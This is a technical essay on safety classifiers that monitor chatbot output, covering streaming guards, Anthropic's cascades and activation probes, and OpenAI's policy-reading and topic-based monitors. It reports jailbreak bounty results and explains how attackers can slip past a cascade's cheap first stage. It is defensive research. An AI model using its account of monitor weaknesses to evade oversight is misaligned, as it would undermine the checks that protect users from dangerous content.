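OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that conventional classifiers learn a policy only from examples that people have labelled, so changing the policy requires retraining. Anthropic's method makes this easier because a model can generate new examples from the revised rules, but the classifier still needs retraining.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads the deployer's policy each time it judges a text, and writes out its reasoning before giving a decision. The hardware shop could allow advice on removing one's own padlock, forbid advice on opening other people's, and revise the wording the next day. Other systems combine the two approaches. *SingGuard* (2026) comes with 27 default categories that a deployer can narrow, extend or replace, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets the deployer choose categories and sensitivity for each call.

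This flexibility reduces accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model received several policies at once and got credit only if it judged a text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts, slightly more than the 43.2% for GPT-5, a much more general model. Because the scoring is strict, these figures understate accuracy on individual policies. A model that judged a text correctly under each of ten policies 93% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. Even so, OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

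*Exstill* (2026), a paper by a chip developer, supports this with a test on 72,229 texts in six languages. The 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3Guard had a higher F1 than the 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss-safeguard on both requests and answers, in English and in the other languages. But such tests favour fixed categories, because their labels follow a conventional idea of harm and a model gets no credit for applying an unusual policy.

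Policy-reading models that decide without reasoning are faster but less stable. *LPG* (2026) found that reordering the list of policies could change their accuracy by up to 7.4 percentage points. Models that reason first took more than ten times as long. For some recent launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computation for safety reasoning. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning may contain invented content that does not match the policy, so it is not a reliable record.

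A dedicated classifier seems better for a danger such as chemical weapons, where the rules change slowly and a miss could be disastrous. A model that reads a written policy is more useful when a new risk appears and no training examples exist yet.

### When labellers disagree

Every score in these comparisons depends on the test labels being correct. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled requests from the dataset behind WildGuard and agreed with the original labels on only 72.5%. They changed 15.2% of the requests from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the language models it tested disagreed on the labels for 10% to 20% of the examples from BeaverTails, one of the test sets in the table.

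People still disagree about how to label cases when they have finer categories to choose from. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people decided whether a guard model should allow, warn, send for review or refuse in each of 27,819 cases. They initially agreed on 85.5% of them.

Some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that chance alone would produce:

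κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. If they agree on 80% of texts and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.60. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) measured a kappa of 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between each of them and ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and more about chemical weapons, so the choice of guard model also affects which kinds of harmful knowledge are flagged most often.

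Disagreement among labellers limits what can be learned from a classifier's score. Suppose a test has 500 harmful and 500 harmless answers, and labellers mislabel 10% of each at random. A perfect classifier would flag the 500 harmful answers, but only 450 of them would be labelled "harmful", so its precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.90. A classifier that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes could score higher without being safer. With errors of this size, the two-point gap between the small and large Qwen3Guard models is weak evidence of which would protect users better.

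Some disagreement between a classifier and a test set's labels reflects different policies rather than mistakes. On requests from Aegis, a test set with strict labels, the larger Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive 2022 test set, it has an F1 of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

Written rules make such choices visible, but they do not guarantee correct labels. In Anthropic's method, a text counts as harmful because a model wrote it to fit a rule describing harmful content, even if it is too vague to help anyone. Sharma and colleagues therefore stress filtering out refusals and off-topic answers. Checking whether the remaining answers would work takes expertise that few labellers have, and nobody can safely test instructions for weapons.

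## Judging an answer while it is being written

Most of the guard models compared above judge complete answers, but chatbots usually display text while the model is still writing. A provider therefore has to choose whether to hold an answer back until a classifier has checked all of it, show the text immediately and check it afterwards, or score the text as the model produces it.

Suppose a model writes 40 tokens per second and an answer has 800 tokens. If the provider holds the answer back until it has been checked, the user waits 20 seconds for the first word. If the provider shows the answer as it is written and checks it afterwards, the user doesn't wait but has up to 20 seconds to read and copy a harmful answer. Developers using OpenAI's moderation scores have only these two options, because the scores arrive with the complete answer. Scoring during generation can stop a harmful answer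 after a few words, but the classifier has to judge it from only the part written so far.

Cloud companies offer a compromise. By default, Amazon's cloud service holds back one or more chunks of text and checks them before releasing them. This adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Microsoft's documentation on *content streaming* describes a similar default and an option that shows each token immediately while the filter runs in parallel. In 2023, Microsoft warned that this faster option might expose users to harmful passages that the default would have blocked, and limited it to approved customers.

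### Stopping too early or too late

*HaloGuard 2.0* explains that moderating an answer as it streams adds two errors to the usual false positives and false negatives. The guard may stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or it may stop a harmful one only after the harmful text has appeared on the screen. If a hardware shop's chatbot begins "To open this padlock without the key, you would first need", the next words could be "proof that it is yours" or the name of a tool. The guard must either stop there and risk cutting off a harmless answer, or wait and risk letting the method through.

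Checking an answer repeatedly while it is being written makes a false alarm more likely. If a classifier wrongly flags harmless text in 0.5% of checks and checks an answer 16 times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995¹⁶, or 7.7%, assuming independent errors. The real increase is usually smaller because successive checks read much of the same text.

A guard trained on complete answers can flag many harmless answers when it judges them as they are being written. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several guards on answers that grew sentence by sentence. On their own test set, which includes models' written reasoning, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of the harmless answers at some point, though its F1 on complete answers from the same set was 91.8. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was built for partial text, flagged 13% of the harmless answers.

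### A probability for every token

HaloGuard 2.0 is a small open-weight guard with 0.8 billion weights. The authors of its technical report, Ashmiya Lenin, Navaneeth Sangameswaran and Preetham S, work for Astroware AI, the company that makes it. After each token of an answer, the guard returns the probability that the answer so far is unsafe:

pₜ = P(unsafe | request, r₁, …, rₜ)

Here r₁ to rₜ are the answer's tokens up to position t. The guard reads the request for context but does not score it.

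To train such a guard, developers need a label for every token. The Astroware team marks the onset of each harmful answer, which is the start of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe. If an answer opens with a refusal but then gives a procedure, the onset is where the procedure begins. Tokens before the onset get the label 0, as do all tokens in harmless answers, and tokens from the onset on get 1. In answers that turn harmful partway through, mistakes within 16 tokens of the onset count three to five times as much in training, so that the guard learns when to react.

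The provider's software still has to turn the scores into a decision. It stops the answer at the first token that meets either of two conditions:

pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70

With five invented scores, the rule works like this:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.975 or above? | no | no | no | no | no |
| This and the previous score both 0.70 or above? | no | no | no | no | yes |

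The rule fires at the fifth token. A single threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the answer at the second token, because of a spike in the score that disappeared one token later. A rule that required a long run of high scores would ignore such spikes but could never stop a very short answer. In the Merkel example, the whole answer may be the single token "German", which only the 0.975 condition can catch. Such answers are rare in test sets, so a rule that misses all of them can still have a high F1 score.

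The guard scores one token while the chatbot's model writes the next, so it causes a delay only if it is slower than the model. On one high-end processor, it took 23.7 milliseconds to score one new token in each of 64 simultaneous answers. The team divides this by 64 and reports 0.37 milliseconds per token, which measures total capacity. Each answer still waits 23.7 milliseconds for its next score, so a model that writes more than about 42 tokens per second in each answer would write faster than the guard can score in this set-up. *PGuard* (2026) describes a design that takes its scores from the same computation that produces the next token, and can reduce computation by scoring only every few tokens.

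### A guard that judged the request

The Astroware team first trained a guard on 478,532 answers organised by a written constitution. To test whether its verdicts depended on the answers, they built 332 matched pairs, each with one request and two answers, one that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed harmless. A guard handled a pair correctly if it flagged only the harmful answer.

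| Result for the first guard | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flagged only the harmful answer (correct) | 13.9% |
| Flagged both | 45.8% |
| Flagged neither | 40.4% |
| Flagged only the harmless answer | 0% |

In about 86% of pairs, the guard gave both answers the same verdict. The team concludes that it was judging the request, which both answers shared. As evidence, they cite the fact that it got no pairs the wrong way round, reasoning that a guard that read the answers would sometimes do so. But a guard that ignored the answers completely should not have got 13.9% of pairs right and none backwards, so this one must have used the answers to some extent.

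The timing of the flags is stronger evidence. In the harmful answers, the guard's first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harmful content began. On public test sets, a later version of the guard raised 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens, when there was almost nothing to read except the request.

The training data encouraged this shortcut. Of the 144,721 harmful answers in the first corpus, 97.8% were labelled harmful from the first token, even when it was a word such as "Sure" or "To", because the models that wrote them tended to comply immediately. The guard could predict that label only from the request, so training rewarded it for giving a high score as soon as it saw a dangerous request. The corpus had few answers that started harmless and became harmful, so the guard had little chance to learn to wait for harmful content.

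This is a serious fault in a second line of defence, because a guard that judges the request tends to miss the same cases that the input check misses.

### The correction and its cost

The team corrected the guard with a second corpus of 106,043 answers. Nearly every harmless answer in it is paired with a harmful answer to the same request, similar in wording and length. In 51.2% of the harmful answers, the harm starts only after a harmless opening. The team generated the two parts separately, so it knew exactly where the harm began.

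The team chose this design after two failed attempts. In the first, they relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as harmless without adding harmful twins. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. In the second, different models wrote the two answers in each pair. The share of pairs handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on public test sets rose by only 0.16 points, probably because the guard had partly learned to recognise each model's style. The team then had the same model write both twins.

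They trained a copy of the first guard on the new corpus, averaged its weights with the original's, and released the result. Macro F1, here the unweighted average of F1 over six English test sets, rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%. The best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 81.0 on the same sets. The best versions of Qwen3Guard that read complete answers score 83.6 and are at least five times larger.

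The gain may be smaller on other data. The team collected the first guard's errors partly from these six test sets and designed the second corpus around those errors. It kept the test texts out of the training data, but the guard was still trained on the kinds of case those tests contain. The team also chose the thresholds of 0.975 and 0.70 on the same sets. When it chose the thresholds on one half of each set and tested the guard on the other half, the average was 83.3. That check doesn't account for the tests' influence on the training data.

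Averaging the weights also undid some of the correction. In an earlier round, the retrained copy alone caught 72.6% of answers that turn harmful midway, while the equal average caught 47.6% but had a higher macro F1 (81.0 against 76.3). The released model is a compromise that favours general accuracy. The team suggests giving the retrained copy more weight where catching harm early matters most. It does not publish the share of matched pairs that the released guard handles correctly, so it is unclear how much of the original fault remains.

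Results also vary widely between test sets. The released guard misses 30.1% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest and wrongly flags 27.0% of the harmless ones in Aegis 2.0. Its developers trained it only on final answers, so it is not designed to check a model's written reasoning.

### Finding the first harmful token

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Alibaba's guard, also scores every token, but its developers had to find where harmful content began in existing answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two tests for this. In the first, several language models continue the answer from each token, and the token passes if the complete-answer version of Qwen3Guard judges at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial.

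This test alone would often mark the onset too early, because a model may continue a harmless opening with something harmful. A large language model therefore also judges the text up to that token without predicting what comes next. The first token that passes both tests is the onset. In use, the guard flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row. HaloGuard 2.0 adopted this rule and added the 0.975 condition.

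Qwen3Guard-Stream loses about two points of F1 compared with the complete-answer version, but it needs much less computation. If a complete-answer guard checks a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens and rereads everything each time, it processes about 16,900 tokens, while the streaming version processes each token once.

The Qwen team also tested the timing of the guard's flags on 813 answers in which people had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. The first flag fell in that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Written reasoning was harder for the guard, which detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of the 569 examples that included it.

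### Stopping after the first 18%

Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), built a monitor that counts suspicious tokens over the whole answer and stops it once k tokens have reached the threshold, even if they are far apart. With the five scores in the HaloGuard example and a threshold of 0.70, it would stop at the fourth token for k = 2 and at the fifth for k = 3. As k increased to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Because isolated false alarms add up, the monitor is more likely to stop a long harmless answer than a short one.

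A language model first marked the harmful sentences in the training data. The team then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful. This method is crude, since many of these words are harmless on their own. The team also trained the monitor to judge the complete answer, which gave its token scores some information about how answers tend to continue.

On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after the first 18% of their tokens, and it caught more than 80% of harmful answers within the first 30%. Its accuracy was close to that of classifiers that read the whole answer. But the 18% figure doesn't measure how much harm the user had already seen. Harmful answers in this dataset average about 416 words, with harmful words spread fairly evenly through them, so by the 18% point a user could have read about 75 words, some of them harmful.

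The same experiments seem to include another case of a guard judging the request rather than the answer. Li and colleagues took a 7-billion-weight classifier trained on complete answers and applied it to partial ones. It had a precision of 67.9% and a recall of 98.4% for harmful answers. They attribute the low precision to the mismatch between training and use. However, a rule that flagged every answer to a harmful request would have nearly the same precision and recall on their full dataset, 67.5% and 98.8%. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that most verdicts depended on the request, or on clues to it in the answer's opening words.

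### Forecasting harm

All of these guards have to judge a text whose remaining tokens do not exist yet, a limitation that *FreoStream* (2026) also tries to overcome. StreamGuard, the system that Kavumba and colleagues present in *Predict, Don't React*, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. For its training data, four language models each continue a partial answer four times, and Qwen3Guard scores the 16 results between 0 and 1. The target for that point is the average:

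v̂ₜ = (1/16) Σₘ score(request, answer up to t + continuation m)

If 12 continuations score 1 (harmful) and four score 0 (harmless), the target is 0.75, even if the text so far contains no instructions. Under Qwen3Guard-Stream's labelling, the same text would still count as safe. Forecasting lets the guard stop an answer before the harm appears, but the guard will also stop some answers that would have turned out harmless, as a quarter of the continuations did in this example.

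Kavumba and colleagues compared the larger versions of both guards on the Qwen team's 813 answers.

| Result | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the end of the first harmful sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Stopped later | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never stopped | 4.9% | 7.9% |

On a separate set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, the false-positive rates were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%. Forecasting therefore seems to reduce misses without causing more false alarms.

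The timing test is fairly easy, though. It counts a stop as on time even if the user has seen the whole harmful sentence. In 91% of the examples, that sentence is the first in the answer, so a guard that judged only the request could do well. The test provides little evidence about how guards handle answers that turn harmful later, where the first HaloGuard model failed.

The method for combining StreamGuard's 16 scores determines which error the guard makes more often. Using the highest score instead of the average stopped 95.1% of harmful answers on time, but raised false positives on the harmless set from 4.5% to 6.8%. Using the lowest score reduced false positives to 4.1%, but only 82.5% of the stops were on time.

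### How much text to hold back

Even an accurate streaming guard usually needs a few harmful tokens before it reacts. The Astroware team therefore advises holding back a short stretch of text before displaying it when a provider cannot tolerate any leak on the most dangerous topics.

The delay can be small if the check runs while the model continues to write. Yu and colleagues' guard, SentGuard, checks one short chunk while the model writes the next, and the user sees only checked text. In their simulation, answers averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to the answer. Overlapping the checks with the writing added only 36 milliseconds, for the final check, when the model wrote at up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model finished each chunk before the guard had checked the previous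 one, and the delay grew to 102.5 milliseconds.

These figures measure the delay at the end of the answer. The user also waits for the first chunk, but at 40 tokens per second this takes only about 0.3 seconds, including the check. If the entire 160-token answer were held back, the user would wait about four seconds.

Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones at some point. On WildGuardTest, Yu and colleagues found that it caught 88.7% of harmful answers within two sentences, while Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 52.8%, at similar false-positive rates (4.5% and 4.0%). A one-sentence buffer still gives no protection if the guard recognises the harm only in the next sentence. The mechanism in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) enforces a narrow, explicitly defined text policy exactly but, unlike a trained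 guard, cannot recognise a paraphrase.

Holding back text also lets the provider replace a bad passage before anyone sees it. The Qwen team tested a system with a 40-token buffer that discards flagged text and has the model try again, up to five times. For a small model tested without written reasoning, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries made users wait for about 70 extra tokens on average, or nearly two seconds at 40 tokens per second.

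The right buffer depends on how much a short leak could reveal. The first ten words of a long laboratory procedure probably help nobody, but a single quantity or ingredient name may be all that an attacker lacks. If the request suggests a topic where such a detail could be harmful, the provider can hold back the whole answer until it has been checked and continue to stream other answers.

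## Screening all traffic with context, cascades and probes

A provider that wants to catch rare dangerous answers has to check every conversation, so the cost of each check matters. Anthropic's first classifiers for chemical weapons added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also read the request and the answer separately, so they could miss answers that look harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed both problems. Anthropic built a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, added a cheaper classifier to check traffic first, and then replaced the cheaper one with a tiny classifier inside the guarded model.

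### Reading the answer together with the request

An exchange classifier first scores the request alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier scores it in batches of tokens, taking into account the request and everything written so far. It can therefore recognise answers such as the one-word "German" in the Merkel example. The software stores the classifier's computations for earlier text, so the classifier does not have to reprocess a long request for every batch.

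Anthropic needed no new training data for this because it applied its existing request classifier, trained from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, to whole exchanges. It dropped the separate answer classifier, though it could have kept it as an extra check. The new design needed about 50% more computation than the old one because a Haiku-sized model now checked the answers instead of a smaller one.

Anthropic then paid outside testers to attack both designs. As in the first study, they looked for a universal jailbreak, this time for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the eight questions, it gets answers that meet the first study's standard for detail.

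Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the old design and two in the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

### Passing on only the suspicious cases

In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The first stage of Anthropic's cascade was a small internal model, and the second was a classifier trained from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost about three times as much to run. A flag from the first stage only sent the exchange to the second, which decided whether to block it. False positives at the first stage therefore used extra computation but did not annoy users, so the team could set a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks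 in its internal test data. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives the formula for the cost of such a system:

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of compute each stage uses on one exchange, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that reach the second stage. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total much. If C₂ is 1, Anthropic's cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43, per exchange. The first stage uses less compute per exchange than the second, but it runs on every exchange. It therefore accounts for 77% of the total, and any further large saving had to come from reducing its share.

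The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from the newer second-stage classifier, which used about a third as much computation as its predecessor even when it read all traffic. Adding the first stage reduced computation by a further factor of roughly two.

A cascade also has a weakness that ordinary layers do not, because a harmful answer gets through if either stage misses it. When refusal training is followed by an output check, the answer has to get past both. An attacker facing a cascade can succeed by making an exchange look harmless to the small classifier, since the exchange then never reaches the large one. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches about 93%, and even a perfect second stage could not raise this above 98%.

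### A probe inside the model

The guarded model already does a great deal of work that a classifier would otherwise repeat. For every token, it computes thousands of activations in each of its layers, uses them to choose the next token and then has little further use for them. A linear probe is a very small classifier that turns these numbers into a probability of harm:

pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all layers at token t. W contains one learned weight for each activation, so Wᵀψₜ is a weighted sum, and b is a learned constant. Their sum, zₜ, is the logit. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a probability, so a logit of −3 becomes 0.05, 0 becomes 0.50 and 3 becomes 0.95.

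For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, more than 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe is difficult because it has to score every token, but Anthropic's training data have only one label for each complete exchange. HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream solved this by locating where the harmful content starts in each training answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead changed how the training procedure uses the single label.

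Their first change was to average the logits over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

If 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 9, that one token alone would give a probability above 0.999, but the average logit of −2.25 gives 0.10. Averaging therefore lets a run of suspicious tokens stop an answer without letting an isolated spike do so. HaloGuard requires two high scores in a row for the same reason. A window of 16 tokens worked about best, and much longer windows made the probe worse. In live use, the software replaces the window with a running average in which older tokens gradually lose influence, because this requires storing only one number. The drawback of averaging is that a single decisive word hardly moves the score.

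The second change was to give the tokens unequal weights in the training penalty:

penalty = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the penalty that Anthropic also used to train its first classifiers, and y is the label of the whole exchange. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and grow exponentially with the averaged logit, which is called softmax weighting. The tokens that the probe scores as most harmful therefore determine most of the penalty. The constant τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on those tokens. When τ is very small, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when it is very large, all tokens count equally.

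The weighting is meant to keep a harmless opening from being scored as harmful because of what follows. Suppose two of the hardware shop's conversations begin with the same explanation of how a padlock works. One continues with instructions for breaking into a neighbour's shed and is labelled 1. The other ends with advice to call a locksmith and is labelled 0. With equal weights, training pulls the score for the shared opening towards 1 in the first conversation and towards 0 in the second, so the probe would settle at 0.5 for harmless text. With softmax weights, the probe can give the opening a low score while adding almost nothing to the training loss, even in the conversation that turns harmful.

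An invented exchange with three scored positions shows the size of the effect. The averaged logits are −4, −4 and 3, so the probe assigns harm a very low probability at the first two positions and a fairly high one at the third.

| Label of the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange turns harmful at the end, the scores are exactly right, yet equal weights produce a large penalty. If it stays harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and softmax weights make the penalty for it about three times as large. The larger penalty suits a streaming classifier, because one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

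The weighting lets the probe wait for harmful content but doesn't force it to, so the probe could still learn to judge the request, as the first HaloGuard model did. A test with matched pairs of answers would reveal this, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not report one.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts by human attackers whose earlier work was not in the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. Each of the two changes reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks when it read all the model's layers, and more when it read fewer. It did better than the small first-stage classifier in the cascade and almost as well as the classifier trained from Haiku 4.5.

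However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. In the test, an attack counted as stopped if a flag came anywhere in the answer, even if the user could already have read the dangerous part.

### Probes and small classifiers compared

In a 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared a wider range of classifiers that use little compute. They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons, and tested them on about 6,500 harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. All the classifiers read only the request, which contains most of the text a provider has to process. The table shows how much compute they use as a share of what the guarded model uses. The figures marked "about" are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret.

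| Classifier | Extra computation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a running average | about 0.1% | Between the separate models that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe that reads the activations after an added question about harm | 3% | Similar to the running-average probe |
| Retrained copy of the guarded model's last layer | about 4.25% | Similar to the separate model that costs 25% |
| Probe on the average of all activations | about 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate model, which costs 0.6% |

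The last row shows why the running average matters. When the probe averages over the whole of a long request, a few dangerous sentences barely change its score. The retrained layer does so well because it starts from what the guarded model has already computed, whereas a small separate model has to process the text from scratch.

The team also used these classifiers as the first stage of a cascade whose second stage was as large as the guarded model. If a probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute and passes 5% of harmless traffic to the second stage, screening that traffic takes 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1% of the model's compute. The best first stages reduced the compute needed for screening more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, because the first stage cleared harmless requests that the second would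 have flagged.

All these results come from attacks that did not target the classifiers. The human attackers had worked against other models with other safeguards, so they could not learn what the probes missed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, because probes are part of the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. In its summary of the 2026 system, Anthropic counters that an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal activations. Settling the disagreement requires attacks on a working probe, which the 2026 study provides.

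### Combining the probe and the classifier

The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier trained from Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose a hospital technician asks about disinfectants and the probe returns a logit of 2.0, enough to escalate the exchange to the larger classifier. If the classifier returns −4.0, the final score is 1.10 − 1.80 = −0.70, a probability of 0.33. If it returns 1.0, the final score is 1.55, a probability of 0.82. The classifier can reverse the probe's result, but only if its logit is fairly negative.

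The probe's score remains useful after a stronger classifier has read the exchange because the two make different mistakes. On the 7,000 attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers, and it took less compute. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the same data it used for the comparison, which slightly overstates how well the combinations perform, but equal weights did almost as well.

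For a second line of defence, the correlation between the monitor's failures and the model's failures to refuse matters at least as much. Karne found that monitors tend to miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Probes may share this weakness because they read the activations of the same model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not report how far their probe's failures overlap with those of refusal training.

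On the attack data, the combination was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute. The saving is smaller on real traffic, where the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. If these are of average length, the second-stage classifier uses about an eighteenth of the compute it would need without the probe. Five in every 10,000 exchanges end in a refusal.

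### Four systems under attack

The table compares the designs in the order Anthropic developed them. Computation is relative to the first design, not to the chatbot.

| System | Guarded model | Relative computation | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
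| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

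The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than the 0.38% of the original 2025 system. But it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% of Anthropic's newer version of that design, shown in the first row of the table. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Its rate comes from a month in which the classifiers ran on real traffic without blocking anything, while the other rates come from the first week of actual deployment. All four rates presumably include some requests that the system was right to refuse.

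The evidence on robustness is much thinner, because the counts are so small. Per thousand queries, testers found 0.0187 vulnerabilities in the first design and 0.0088 in the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by more than half. To see how easily luck could produce this difference, suppose the two were equally robust and every query had the same independent chance of success. Testers found 15 vulnerabilities in total and aimed 24.5% of the queries at the exchange classifier. The chance that it would account for two or fewer of the 15 is

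Σₖ C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25, for k = 0, 1 and 2

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 15. A result at least this favourable would therefore occur about a quarter of the time without any real improvement. The same calculation gives about 15% for the final system against the first design. Between the final system and the cascade, there is no detectable difference, since a split at least as favourable as one against five would occur about half the time.

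The three systems that read the request and answer together had a combined eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the design that did not. If context made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur only about 4% to 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that context helps, although the pooled systems also differ in other ways.

The queries were also far from independent. Testers sent the final system 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. One skilled person might find several vulnerabilities or none. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than calculated here.

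Conditions also changed between the rounds. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have made successful attacks more likely. But Anthropic reduced the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from pursuing or reporting them. The guarded models differed too, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues think this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

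No participant in the paid programme found an attack on the cascade that worked on all eight questions. However, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system either, but given the outside experts' success against the cascade, this is only limited evidence that none exists. Some weaknesses found during development were faults in the surrounding software rather than in the classifiers' judgement, and these could let harmful exchanges through just as effectively as a clever prompt.

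### A topic classifier and a reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks the topic of the conversation. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, scan every conversation to decide whether it concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags the content, a second model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy-reading model, reasons about where the answer falls in a written classification of threats. This second model blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

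The first stage of a cascade can filter by topic, even though topic is a poor guide to danger, as the padlock answers showed, because this stage only has to avoid misses. Recognising that a conversation is about biology is easier than recognising that it is harmful, and an attacker would have to hide the subject itself to avoid the second stage. However, a student's homework on viruses goes to the reasoning monitor along with an attacker's request. Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm from the start, so it can clear most of the homework with little compute, but this is a harder task for a much simpler classifier.

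For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that detect signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. When a classifier detects such signs, the software pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate system checks the conversation. If that check confirms the harm, generation stops. Otherwise, the text continues. This delays only suspicious answers, instead of holding back a fixed amount of every answer.

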